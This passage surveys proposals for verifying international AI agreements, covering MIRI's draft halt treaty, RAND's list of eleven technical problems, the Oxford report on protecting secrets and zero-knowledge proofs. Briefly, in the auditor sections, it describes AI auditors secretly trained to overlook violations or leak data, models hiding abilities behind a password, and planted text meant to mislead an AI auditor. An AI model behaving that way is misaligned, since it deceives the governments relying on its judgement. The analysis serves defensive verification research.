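The claim is convincing for things that an inspector can see. Counting chips, checking cables and installing cameras require no new technology, and MIRI expects that inspections could start almost immediately once states agreed to them. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, is a precedent that led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Access is also enough to confirm a complete shutdown. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the owner could take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table, although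 nobody could then use them.

For chips in use, the Prover would have to give inspectors access to its code as well as the building. This access would replace the missing technology, but it would expose the secrets that the technology was meant to protect. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the damage by using inspectors who live on site and have little contact with their home country. They also concede that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the chips are running the code they are shown. Confirming this would require some of the secure hardware that the inspectors were supposed to replace.

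Access helps even less with tests of models, because a poor test is no better when inspectors watch the developer carry it out.

Inspections also become harder as the number of sites grows, and more sensitive if AI chips share a building with military equipment. Scher and Thiergart therefore advised governments to concentrate chips in fewer places and to keep AI data centres separate from military facilities.

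### What a halt adds

MIRI's draft treaty also relies on inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips at first, because adequate on-chip security features were probably still two to five years away. That estimate came from a 2024 study, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since. They write that their numbers are guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

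The draft prohibits all new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some leading models had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. A less strict threshold rule might apply only to runs larger than any so far, and allow them if the developer meets certain conditions.

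Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall downloaded copies, so the draft limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP.

The draft also lowers the size at which a site must be monitored. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to move them there. They would then have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

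Unlike a simple threshold rule, the coalition's agreement would ban research that leads to more capable general-purpose AI, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

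Finally, a halt might have to last for decades. It would end only when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, for instance after years of successful research on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The verification system would have to keep working throughout, even as chips and knowledge changed.

### How the number of sites grows

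The limits determine how small a site can be and still matter. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly an H100 at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, completes

(4 × 10¹⁴) × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day.

Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the number of chip-days it needs:

| Size of the run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
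| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 32,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's limit for new models) | 29,000 | 320 |
| 10²³ FLOP (its limit for further training of older models) | 2,900 | 32 |
| 10²² FLOP (its limit for training without approval) | 290 | 3 |

A country with a million AI chips could fill at most 31 sites with 32,000 chips each, but about 3,100 sites with 320 each. Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore require a Verifier to watch 100 times as many sites. The draft avoids much of this work by concentrating the declared chips, so that inspectors do not have to visit thousands of legal sites, but it cannot concentrate chips that their owners hide.

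Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 32,000 chips, which is well within the range they consider detectable. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 320, or about 80 if a developer evading the agreement were willing to take a year, and both numbers fall below that range.

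The limit of 16 chips is meant to make forbidden runs impractically slow. By the calculation above, a group that small would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume a less precise number format, which allows faster computing. But about 20 such groups working together could finish in 90 days, with chips worth around $10 million.

The draft forbids such cooperation, and treats chips as one group if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second. That limit is a weak physical barrier to cooperation. For a model with 50 billion weights, a connection just below the limit could carry a full set of gradients in about half a minute. If a 90-day run had 10,000 steps, each step would last about 13 minutes, so the transfers would slow the run only slightly. To enforce the ban, the Verifier would have to discover that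 the groups were cooperating.

A more gradual treaty could begin with the sites that are easiest to find. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which governments declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. They compare this with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests but left out underground ones, which were hard to detect. But a gradual approach would give states more time to hide chips.

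### Whether a halt is easier to check

A halt simplifies some of an inspector's work. A threshold rule with conditions may allow a large training run, so the inspector has to check how the developer carried it out. Under a halt, all large training is suspect. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

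The physical signatures of permitted jobs would also be more useful. Companies could keep offering their existing models, and the normal pattern of power use and network traffic would stay the same as long as those models and the software around them didn't change. If developers kept releasing new models, inspectors would have to examine the code again each time.

Verifying the medium-sized runs that the draft still allows would not be as simple. For every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit all the training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve it in person. A run at the bottom of that range needs only 290 chip-days, so these reviews could require a large staff of inspectors and expose many developers' methods.

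Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 1.2 × 10²², and 16 chips could train it in 22 days instead of five years. To provide the same protection, the limit on unmonitored groups would have to fall from 16 chips to a fifth of one chip, and the rule would begin to cover ordinary consumer computers.

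Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same researchers, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A Verifier might have little warning of another such invention.

Threshold rules have this problem too, and may face it sooner, because they allow research to continue. However, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP can be lowered further. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in just over four years 10²⁴ FLOP could produce what 10²⁶ produces now. A halt starts at the lower figure and may have to last much longer, so its success depends on the research ban. That ban is difficult to check, since researchers could test new ideas in runs below 10²² FLOP, which nobody has to report. The draft's inspectors would look for the results in larger, approved runs, but a state that was hiding its research would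 have little reason to submit those runs for approval.

A halt also leaves most of the chips in place. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might have little time to react. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more, but people would lose access to existing AI systems in the meantime.

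A halt is easier to check in large, known data centres and harder everywhere else. Baker and colleagues' weakest-part rule suggests that the difficulty elsewhere matters more, since a violator would use a few hundred chips in an undeclared building. Scher and colleagues expect even the 16-chip limit to be challenging to enforce, and say it might have to fall to eight.

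## RAND's 2025 list: eleven technical problems in three layers

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which RAND published in July 2025, Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks, Miles Brundage and Lennart Heim looked for ways to complete all four verification tasks against a major government determined to cheat, and listed what engineers still had to invent. They considered only violations that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so a few hundred chips in an undeclared building would fall outside the list's scope. The paper had not yet gone through peer review.

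Baker and colleagues collected possible methods from research on AI governance, arms control and domestic regulation. They also asked 18 unnamed experts, in fields such as computer security, hardware and machine learning, to point out errors and gaps in interviews. For each method, they estimated the chance of detecting a violation, the rate of false alarms, the risk to secrets, the set-up time and the cost. They then looked for ways to cheat, changed the design to prevent them, and repeated this until further progress would have required a separate research project.

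This process produced more than 20 methods. For the main ones, Baker and colleagues could describe a plausible defence against every attack they thought of. They classed others, such as satellite images and financial audits, as supplementary because a Prover could clearly get round them or because they cover too little. Many of the devices did not exist yet, so these are judgements about designs.

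### Six layers

Baker and colleagues grouped the main methods into six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four tasks, so it could in principle verify compliance alone.

Three of the layers are technical. The first uses security features inside the AI chips to record what the chips do. The second uses network taps to copy some of the data passing between chips, which the Verifier compares with the declared work. The third uses analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power draw. The Verifier repeats a sample of the declared jobs on separate chips and uses the sensors to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing.

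The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each applies a single method to all four tasks.

If the layers were independent, even mediocre ones would together make a strong system. Six independent layers, each with a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, would detect it with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98 per cent. But if the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three based on people, the probability would be only 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent.

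Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", although their analysis shows some connections between them. Chips that block forbidden work could make a hidden data centre useless, but someone first has to find the chip factories and any older chips that lack this feature. The layers based on taps and on sensors both need secure computers to analyse the results. The true value probably lies between the two figures, but nobody has measured it.

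### The eleven problems

All eleven technical problems on the list belong to the three technical layers:

| Layer | Problem | What a solution would start from | What it would deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | System software protocol | Trusted system software that can read a chip's memory and programs | Confirmation of which code ran and where the model and data are, despite any disguise |
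| | Hardware design attestation | A scan of a finished chip and the code describing its design | An answer on whether the two match |
| | Hardware security features | Existing designs for secure chips | Open, thoroughly tested designs |
| | Design adoption | Those tested designs | Leading AI chips that include them |
| Network taps | Network tap analysis | Data exchanged between a cluster's chips | Confirmation that the cluster ran only the declared job |
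| | Network taps | Traffic on a connection | A record that both sides trust |
| | Trusted clusters | Declared models and data, and the Verifier's tests | Test results, with nothing else leaking out |
| Analog sensors | Code and data checks | Declared code and data | A warning if they were built to deceive a replay |
| | Workload modelling | A declared job and the cluster's specifications | The best achievable efficiency and the expected physical signature |
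| | Analog sensors | Power draw and other physical traces | Measurements that both sides trust |
| | Tamper-proofing | An AI server | An enclosure that defeats interference |

### Security features in the chips

The chip layer depends on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced the result. The **system software protocol** is difficult because the Prover writes the job and can disguise it. For example, the Prover could export the weights of a forbidden model as what looks like ordinary output, and could generate training data inside the cluster so that none arrives from outside. The software therefore has to track the data inside the cluster while the job runs.

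The certificates are worthless if the chip contains a hidden weakness, and a Chinese Verifier might not trust an American designer to rule one out. For **hardware design attestation**, technicians would first take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and scan each layer with an electron microscope. Comparing the scan with the code that describes the design remains an unsolved problem. Chipmakers use software to turn such code into a physical layout, but running it again may produce a different layout, and processing a single design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A perfect match would show only that the factory followed the design, so the Verifier would still have to search the design itself for deliberate flaws.

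Existing **hardware security features** have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and related functions. Several of the experts recommended a separate part of the chip used only for security, because a simple component is easier to protect. NVIDIA's leading AI chips did not have such a part.

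**Design adoption** is mainly a commercial problem. Chip companies would have to accept slower chips or later releases, and they usually cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore expect chip features to become useful later than other methods, unless existing features prove secure enough.

### Taps and trusted clusters

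Taps avoid this problem because a Verifier can add them to existing data centres and does not have to trust the AI chips. But neighbouring chips exchange data at around a terabyte per second over proprietary connections, and engineers would have to redesign this hardware to fit a tap. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, and more open. **Network taps** on these connections would be easier to install but would miss the traffic inside each server. Even at the lower speed, a one-terabyte drive would fill up in ten seconds, so a tap has to store only samples or process the data as it passes.

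Baker and colleagues call **network tap analysis** an unsolved problem. The Verifier could predict the traffic from the declared code and compare the prediction with the recorded data, or it could try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Neither method works if the chips encrypt their messages, unless the Prover shares the keys with a device that both sides trust.

Such analysis would take place in **trusted clusters**, as in Shavit's scheme. In RAND's version, the Verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the Prover controls the surrounding room and monitors everything that leaves it. RAND lists these clusters under network taps, but the sensor layer would also need them to replay declared jobs and test models.

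### Sensors and dishonest code

Exact replay, the aim of much of the work since Shavit's paper, does not detect a Prover who submits fake training code. The code could skip training and overwrite the weights with values hidden in the data files, and the replay would still reproduce the declared weights. **Code and data checks** are meant to catch such tricks.

Baker and colleagues suggest making the Prover divide its training code into standard parts. Each step would have to follow the form

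Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ), where gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ, Xᵢ).

*Wᵢ* is the set of weights at step *i*, *Xᵢ* is the data used in that step, and *L* is the model's error on those data. The gradient *gᵢ* shows how the error changes with each weight, and the update rule *u* uses the gradients up to that step to calculate the change in the weights. The Verifier could calculate the gradients with its own program and limit *u* to, for example, 10,000 characters of code, which leaves little room for hidden instructions. It could then concentrate on the code for the model and its error, where a cheat would still have some freedom. Baker and colleagues warn that all such checks are rules of thumb and that someone may find new attacks.

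**Workload modelling** is necessary because an idle or inefficient chip can look much like a busy one in the accounts. Depending on the job, AI chips do useful work at anything from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their maximum speed. This percentage is called utilisation. One method of compute accounting calculates how many hours of chip time a declared job explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (maximum FLOP per hour × utilisation).

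Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips that can each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. If the Verifier assumes 40 per cent utilisation, it will expect the run to take 6.9 million chip-hours. A Prover who secretly achieved 50 per cent would need only 5.6 million and could use the other 1.4 million for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the Verifier assumes 50 per cent, an honest developer who achieves only 40 per cent cannot account for a fifth of its chip time.

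Baker and colleagues would assume a high but realistic utilisation and offer honest developers help to reach it. A better model of each job would narrow the gap between the two errors. It could also predict the job's physical signature, such as its power-draw pattern, giving the Verifier a second check.

**Analog sensors** involve a trade-off between cost and precision. A few ordinary electricity meters can measure the power use of a whole data centre, but the readings include cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip would be more accurate, but might require millions of sensors and changes to the servers. Baker and colleagues expect all methods that observe chips from outside to leave significant margins of error. These methods therefore suit agreements under which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

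**Tamper-proofing** would put the whole server in an enclosure that blocks interference. The enclosure could also stop the server from running forbidden work, even in a data centre the Verifier doesn't know about.

### Funding, pilots and red teaming

Baker and colleagues also list three needs that apply to every technical layer. Researchers need funding, which could come from government AI institutes, philanthropists or defence research agencies. Companies and governments need to run pilot programmes. In one precedent, the UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Each design also needs red teaming, in which skilled attackers try to break it. Baker and colleagues suggest using intelligence agencies or an international contest. Because the best attackers and the manufacturers have little time to spare,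 the researchers would build and pilot a design before those attackers test it, and mass-produce it only after that.

By early 2025, most of the listed problems had received little or no work, apart from a few million dollars in grants for related hardware. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the unusual opponent. In computer security, a user can normally trust someone, such as the chip designer or the cloud company, but in an international agreement, a government might order all of them to deceive the Verifier together. Several of the security experts they interviewed said that this differed from the threats they usually study.

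Researchers have since taken up parts of the list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, uses RAND's division of tasks to define its aim of checking declared work and looking for undeclared work in known clusters. But in April 2026 Ansari still placed on-chip metering of computation and hardware off-switches at the research and development stage, and considered them among the mechanisms that treaties need most.

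### What the selection leaves out

Baker and colleagues included a problem only if it was relatively challenging, had received little work for its difficulty, and was potentially important for verification. A solution also had to be unlikely to create technology that is easy to abuse. The list is therefore a guide to neglected research rather than a ranking of the obstacles to a treaty. The problems are lettered within each layer, but unlike Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues give no difficulty ratings or time estimates.

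The list omits some necessary tasks, such as storing sensitive data and counting the hours that chips are active, because Baker and colleagues thought these needed no significant research. It also omits repeatability, because they had found simple remedies for every source of variation they identified in inference. Repeating training is harder, as the overhead of RepOps showed, so this omission looks optimistic.

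The list also barely covers hidden data centres, addressing them mainly through tamper-proof chips and servers. Baker and colleagues thought the other option, tracing chips from the factory as in Shavit's scheme, was less technically demanding. By their weakest-part rule, a treaty could fail because of hidden data centres even if engineers solved all eleven problems.

The list includes only neglected problems, so it omits the design of the rules themselves, which Baker and colleagues call crucial but many researchers already study. Rule design matters because a model could still be dangerous even if a Verifier proved that it took fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or scored below a limit on a test. Where no precise rule is available, Baker and colleagues suggest a cautious threshold that experts review regularly.

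The list omits lie detection because of concern about abuse. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews far more useful to inspectors, but a government could also use them against its own citizens. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the same concern about verification research in general, and adds that published work could guide evaders. Baker and colleagues would publish some details of each method so that outsiders can test it, and keep other details secret.

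These conditions also explain why the three layers based on people have no entries, even though those layers may not be reliable. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence already exist and need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues did not want anyone to develop the main invention that could improve them.

### Whistleblowers

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably omit many others who could notice a violation, such as suppliers and the people who build and maintain data centres. A hidden data centre would involve especially many potential witnesses, because people would have to build it, power it and pay for it.

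If 300 people knew about a violation, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent, the same figure as for Shavit's inspections of 300 chips. With 20 people it would be 18 per cent. Inspectors choose chips at random, but a government could limit the secret to a few loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chance of a report may be much lower.

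Baker and colleagues describe how a programme could make reporting safer. The Prover would have to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby office that the Verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not reveal who was a whistleblower. Employees could use a computer whose screen neither side's representatives can see, both to read the Prover's declarations about their own work and to say whether anything is wrong. An employee who knows of no violation might still notice that a declared project never took place. The two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, to protect other secrets.

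Rewards can help too. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers. Those people reported companies to their own government, but under a treaty the government itself may have ordered the violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore calls for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance and for guarantees of asylum. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past cases to learn what motivates whistleblowers and how whistleblowing unfolds.

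People can also protect the technical layers. To defeat the chip features, a state might need hardware specialists to find a weakness or factory staff to change a design. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said many people in a company would normally know about such a change because it requires several approvals. Another estimated that the United States had only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so a Verifier might be able to identify most of them.

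This protection may weaken as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and data centre staff. They also suggest training the AI systems doing this work to report violations, though someone could remove that training. They think none of the layers based on people is likely to be dependable for violations that use few chips and few people.

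### Interviews and intelligence

An employee can unintentionally reveal a violation in an interview. If several people took part in a false training run, inspectors could question them separately about the same events and look for contradictions. Like whistleblower programmes, interviews could begin soon after an agreement. They are weakest against a small group that has rehearsed its story, and existing lie detectors are not reliable enough to fix this weakness.

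Intelligence agencies can work without the Prover's consent by recruiting informants, intercepting communications or breaking into computers. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would have a strong interest in watching the other. Smaller members could rely on the two countries to watch each other, but they could not easily check an accusation based on secret evidence.

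The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes this role official. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, based on their existing intelligence services. The draft borrows a promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation. This promise would protect remote observation more readily than it would protect spies.

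Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these agencies could find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the agencies may have capabilities that open research does not reflect. Their access could also shrink, because governments want AI companies to protect model weights from theft. Baker and colleagues point out that better security would make it harder to use cyber intelligence for verification.

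## The Oxford report of 2025 and the protection of secrets

Baker and colleagues compared methods partly by the risk each method poses to secrets. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and 25 co-authors made that risk their main subject in *Verification for International AI Governance*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025. They asked how a state could prove that its data centres follow agreed rules without revealing what the chips are computing. Their conclusions are not fully independent of the other lists. Two of the co-authors also worked on those lists, Brundage on the RAND paper and Scher on MIRI's survey, and the team names Shavit's scheme as its main inspiration.

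The Oxford report of 2025 deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites matter too. The second is that algorithms may improve quickly, so a given number of chips could soon produce much more capable systems. The third is that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that a treaty may have to set detailed rules even for that work. A design that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

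The Oxford researchers were less demanding about hidden sites. Their design covers data centres the Verifier knows about, and they leave finding others mostly to satellites and intelligence agencies.

### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues examined five families of agreement. They gave these estimates for typical examples:

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
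|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | Joint work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an emergency in computer systems | No | Maybe |
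| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| | Rules for AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

According to the Oxford report of 2025, states could already verify many AI agreements, but the table shows that these are agreements to share or pool something. States could not yet verify limits on AI development. There are also considerable "political limits", because a state that sends chips abroad has to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse them.

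For data centres, the researchers estimate that a crash programme covering a few important sites might take about a year, and that a more robust system covering more chips might take one to three years of intense work. This is somewhat more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to six years for a data centre that both sides trust. The Oxford researchers assume that most of the new hardware would sit outside the AI chips. Two governments could inspect these simple devices, or make them together in an older factory, and the researchers think engineers might have them ready within months. New security features inside leading chips would take years and need help from companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei.

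Verification is harder for weapons because almost any detail of their design could help an enemy build a countermeasure. A state might try to prove that the AI in a weapon has no control over firing, but an inspector would have to see the design to confirm this. Even then, the inspection would not verify that a human decides when the weapon fires, because a computer elsewhere could send the order.

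A state could instead show that a device has too little computing power to act on its own, but this would also reveal much about the design. Or it could prove that the device contains an approved model, but it would then need to show that nobody had changed the software after the inspection, and the hardware for this does not exist.

Harack and colleagues also discuss a proposal to record how a weapon is used and give the Verifier only hashes of the records. Hashes are the short strings that Shavit's scheme uses to detect changes. The state would show the records to a neutral body later, perhaps after the war. The proposal requires no speculative technology, but someone would have to turn the laws of war into an automated test or else let people read the records. In current international talks, states favour softer measures, under which each state applies its own interpretation of the rules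 to its own weapons.

### A second data centre for checking the first

The Oxford design separates the place where the Prover uses its chips from the place where the checks happen. It works in five steps:

1. Inspectors from both sides confirm what hardware is in the Prover's data centre and how it is connected. Cameras and other sensors then watch for changes.
2. Special network devices produce a hash of everything that enters or leaves each group of chips, including code, data, weights and answers. The Verifier receives the hashes, and the Prover keeps the records.
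3. At an agreed time, the Prover sends encrypted records to a second data centre, which both sides have inspected and guard together. Computers there check that the records match the hashes, so the Prover cannot substitute others.
4. The Verifier supplies its tests. Both sides have reviewed the software that runs them, but neither can see the other's secret data.
5. The computers apply the tests and tell both sides whether the records comply with the rules. Nothing else leaves the building, and the computers delete the records.

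In the second step, the hashes could come from Confidential Computing instead of network devices. If neither side trusts the other's devices, each could install its own, and a mismatch between their hashes would raise an alarm. Only the Prover's device would keep a readable copy of the traffic.

The second data centre could be in a neutral country, because the Prover could more easily tamper with a site on its own territory, and a site on the Verifier's territory would put the Prover's records at risk. Even a neutral host could seize the building, so each side might insist on being able to erase or destroy the memory inside it at any moment.

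It is unclear whether anyone can build such a facility, and Harack and colleagues call this a major uncertainty for the future of AI verification. According to them, no civilian AI data centre is thought to be safe from a determined attack by a leading cyber power, and letting two rivals inspect one makes it harder to secure. Cutting the building off from all outside networks would help, but each side would also want live evidence that the other was not tampering with the machines, and that evidence would have to leave the building.

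The parties would also need to negotiate when the Prover submits its records. The Prover may want to wait months so that any leak would be less useful to a rival, but a forbidden training run could finish during that delay.

The design also works only for rules that a computer can check. It cannot fully cover models that use the internet, as many current AI systems do, because they could send or receive data through the websites they visit. Even without internet access, a dishonest Prover could hide data in the last digits of ordinary-looking numbers.

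### What has to stay secret, and from whom

The records of a training run contain model weights, training data and algorithms, all of which a rival could use. Checking how a company uses a finished model is even more intrusive, because those records contain customers' questions and the model's answers. Even the location of a military's chips may be sensitive.

The Prover has to protect these secrets from the Verifier's government, the country that hosts the second data centre, and hackers working for anyone else. It also has to consider the inspectors, although they can see little of what the chips are computing by walking through a data centre. Harack and colleagues therefore consider such visits much less risky than letting anyone read the records.

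A Verifier could also use a secret test to spy. The Oxford report gives the example of testing whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result would have nothing to do with the treaty, but it would show the Verifier whether that camouflage could hide its own forces.

The Prover would therefore want to check the test before it runs, but the Verifier would not want to reveal the questions. The researchers suggest that specialists from a neutral country examine the questions for both sides. Alternatively, the Verifier could describe the test's purpose in detail, and the computers could replace some of the test's questions with public ones written for the same purpose. A large change in the results would suggest that the description was false. A sophisticated cheat could still defeat these checks, and any secret program used to check the test would also need checking.

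The researchers suggest hiding the location of military chips by putting them in small data centres in shipping containers, though they call the idea highly speculative. Both sides would inspect and seal each container, and the Prover could then move it anywhere. Sensors inside would report any tampering through the Prover's own network. But a Verifier could locate a container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and checking when the container's sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder.

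### Human and AI auditors

A fixed test can miss a clever violation, such as a model trained to hide a dangerous ability until someone enters a password. An auditor with freer access to the records might notice something odd in the training data.

Harack and colleagues describe how people could do this work inside the jointly guarded data centre. Each auditor would examine only what the Prover had agreed to show, and answer each question with a single yes or no. To prevent hidden messages, the auditor could signal the answer with something as simple as a flag that observers can see from far outside the building. Governments already accept a milder form of such access when Microsoft and Huawei let officials examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

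The auditors would still remember what they had seen. A treaty could ban them from working for a government or leading AI company for several years, or even require them to live in isolation for that long. The researchers think isolation would usually be unworkable, but might be worth keeping as an option for a dispute that threatened to end an important agreement. Human auditors also could not read through data sets that may run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes). They would be more useful for reviewing short documents, such as a developer's plan for who may use a model and for what.

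An AI auditor could read much more, and the operators could erase its memory afterwards. Every audit could start from the same copy of the model, so that nothing carried over from one audit to the next. The Oxford design allows for AI auditors, since its tests could include AI systems that read text or watch video.

However, both governments would have to trust the auditor. Whoever trained it might have taught it to ignore certain violations, or to hide information about the Prover in its answers. Ordinary testing might miss this for the same reason it might miss the ability hidden behind a password. The Prover could also plant text in its records to mislead the auditor. Limiting the auditor to yes-or-no answers would reduce the leaks but would not make its judgement more reliable. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers,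 lists confidential analysis by AI models among the questions for future research.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might make a shared building unnecessary for some checks. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a developer could publish a hash of its model's weights and later prove that those weights produced a particular answer, without disclosing any of them.

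To make such a proof, the developer's software turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations linking each step to the next. The developer first commits to all the numbers in the calculation, so that it cannot change them later, and then must answer random mathematical challenges about them. If even one equation is false, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. The software mixes random numbers into the answers to hide the numbers used in the calculation.

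Checking a proof is quick, but making one takes much longer than running the model. To process a token, which is a word or part of a word, a typical language model needs about two operations per weight. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, therefore needs

2 / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds,

or 0.005 picoseconds, per weight and token. *Sable* (2026), published in November, reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 30.2 picoseconds to prove the same work for a model with 13 billion weights. That is about 6,000 times as long. *Sable*'s own system needed 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for a model with 32 billion weights, or roughly 100 to 150 times as long as the chip in the example.

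At that speed, proving 1,000 tokens takes between 15 and 24 seconds. Some of the improvement comes from a newer chip with 3.5 times as many processing cores. More importantly for a treaty, the proofs in *Sable* do not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, another recent system that the paper cites, does hide them and takes 0.56 picoseconds for each weight in use. That figure is for texts of 1,024 tokens, and longer texts take more time per token because the model has to relate each token to more of the others.

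Proving every answer would still take far too much computing for a large service, but a Verifier could collect hashes of all the answers and then choose a random sample to be proved. If a proof takes 100 times as much computing as the answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds 10 per cent to the total. This would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching a company that gave 3,000 answers with an undeclared model, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if it gave just one such answer.

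Performance varies greatly between systems. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving just 16 tokens from the large version of GPT-2 took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor. *NanoZK* (2026) addresses a different leak, in which the size of a proof can reveal something about a model's design. Its proofs stay below 4 kilobytes for each part of a layer, whatever the size of the model. But its tests of complete layers covered only very small ones, which represented each token as a list of at most 128 numbers, compared with 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2.

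A much faster method protects secrets less well. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculation and less than a hundredth of a millisecond to prove each value the Verifier asked about. But it checks only a path through the model and shows the Verifier the weights along that path. Repeated checks would reveal more and more of the model, so they would still have to take place in a secure building.

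Proofs of training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) tested models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest, proving the work on a sample of 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and the Verifier could check the proof in under half a second. The developer also had to commit to the weights, which took 124 to 142 seconds per billion, or about half an hour for the largest model. Training changes the weights at every step, so committing to each new set in a run with 10,000 steps would take more than six months on the same equipment, before any proofs. At 131 seconds per 512 tokens, proving a run on a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years. Many machines could share this work, but a Verifier would realistically have to settle for checking samples of the run.

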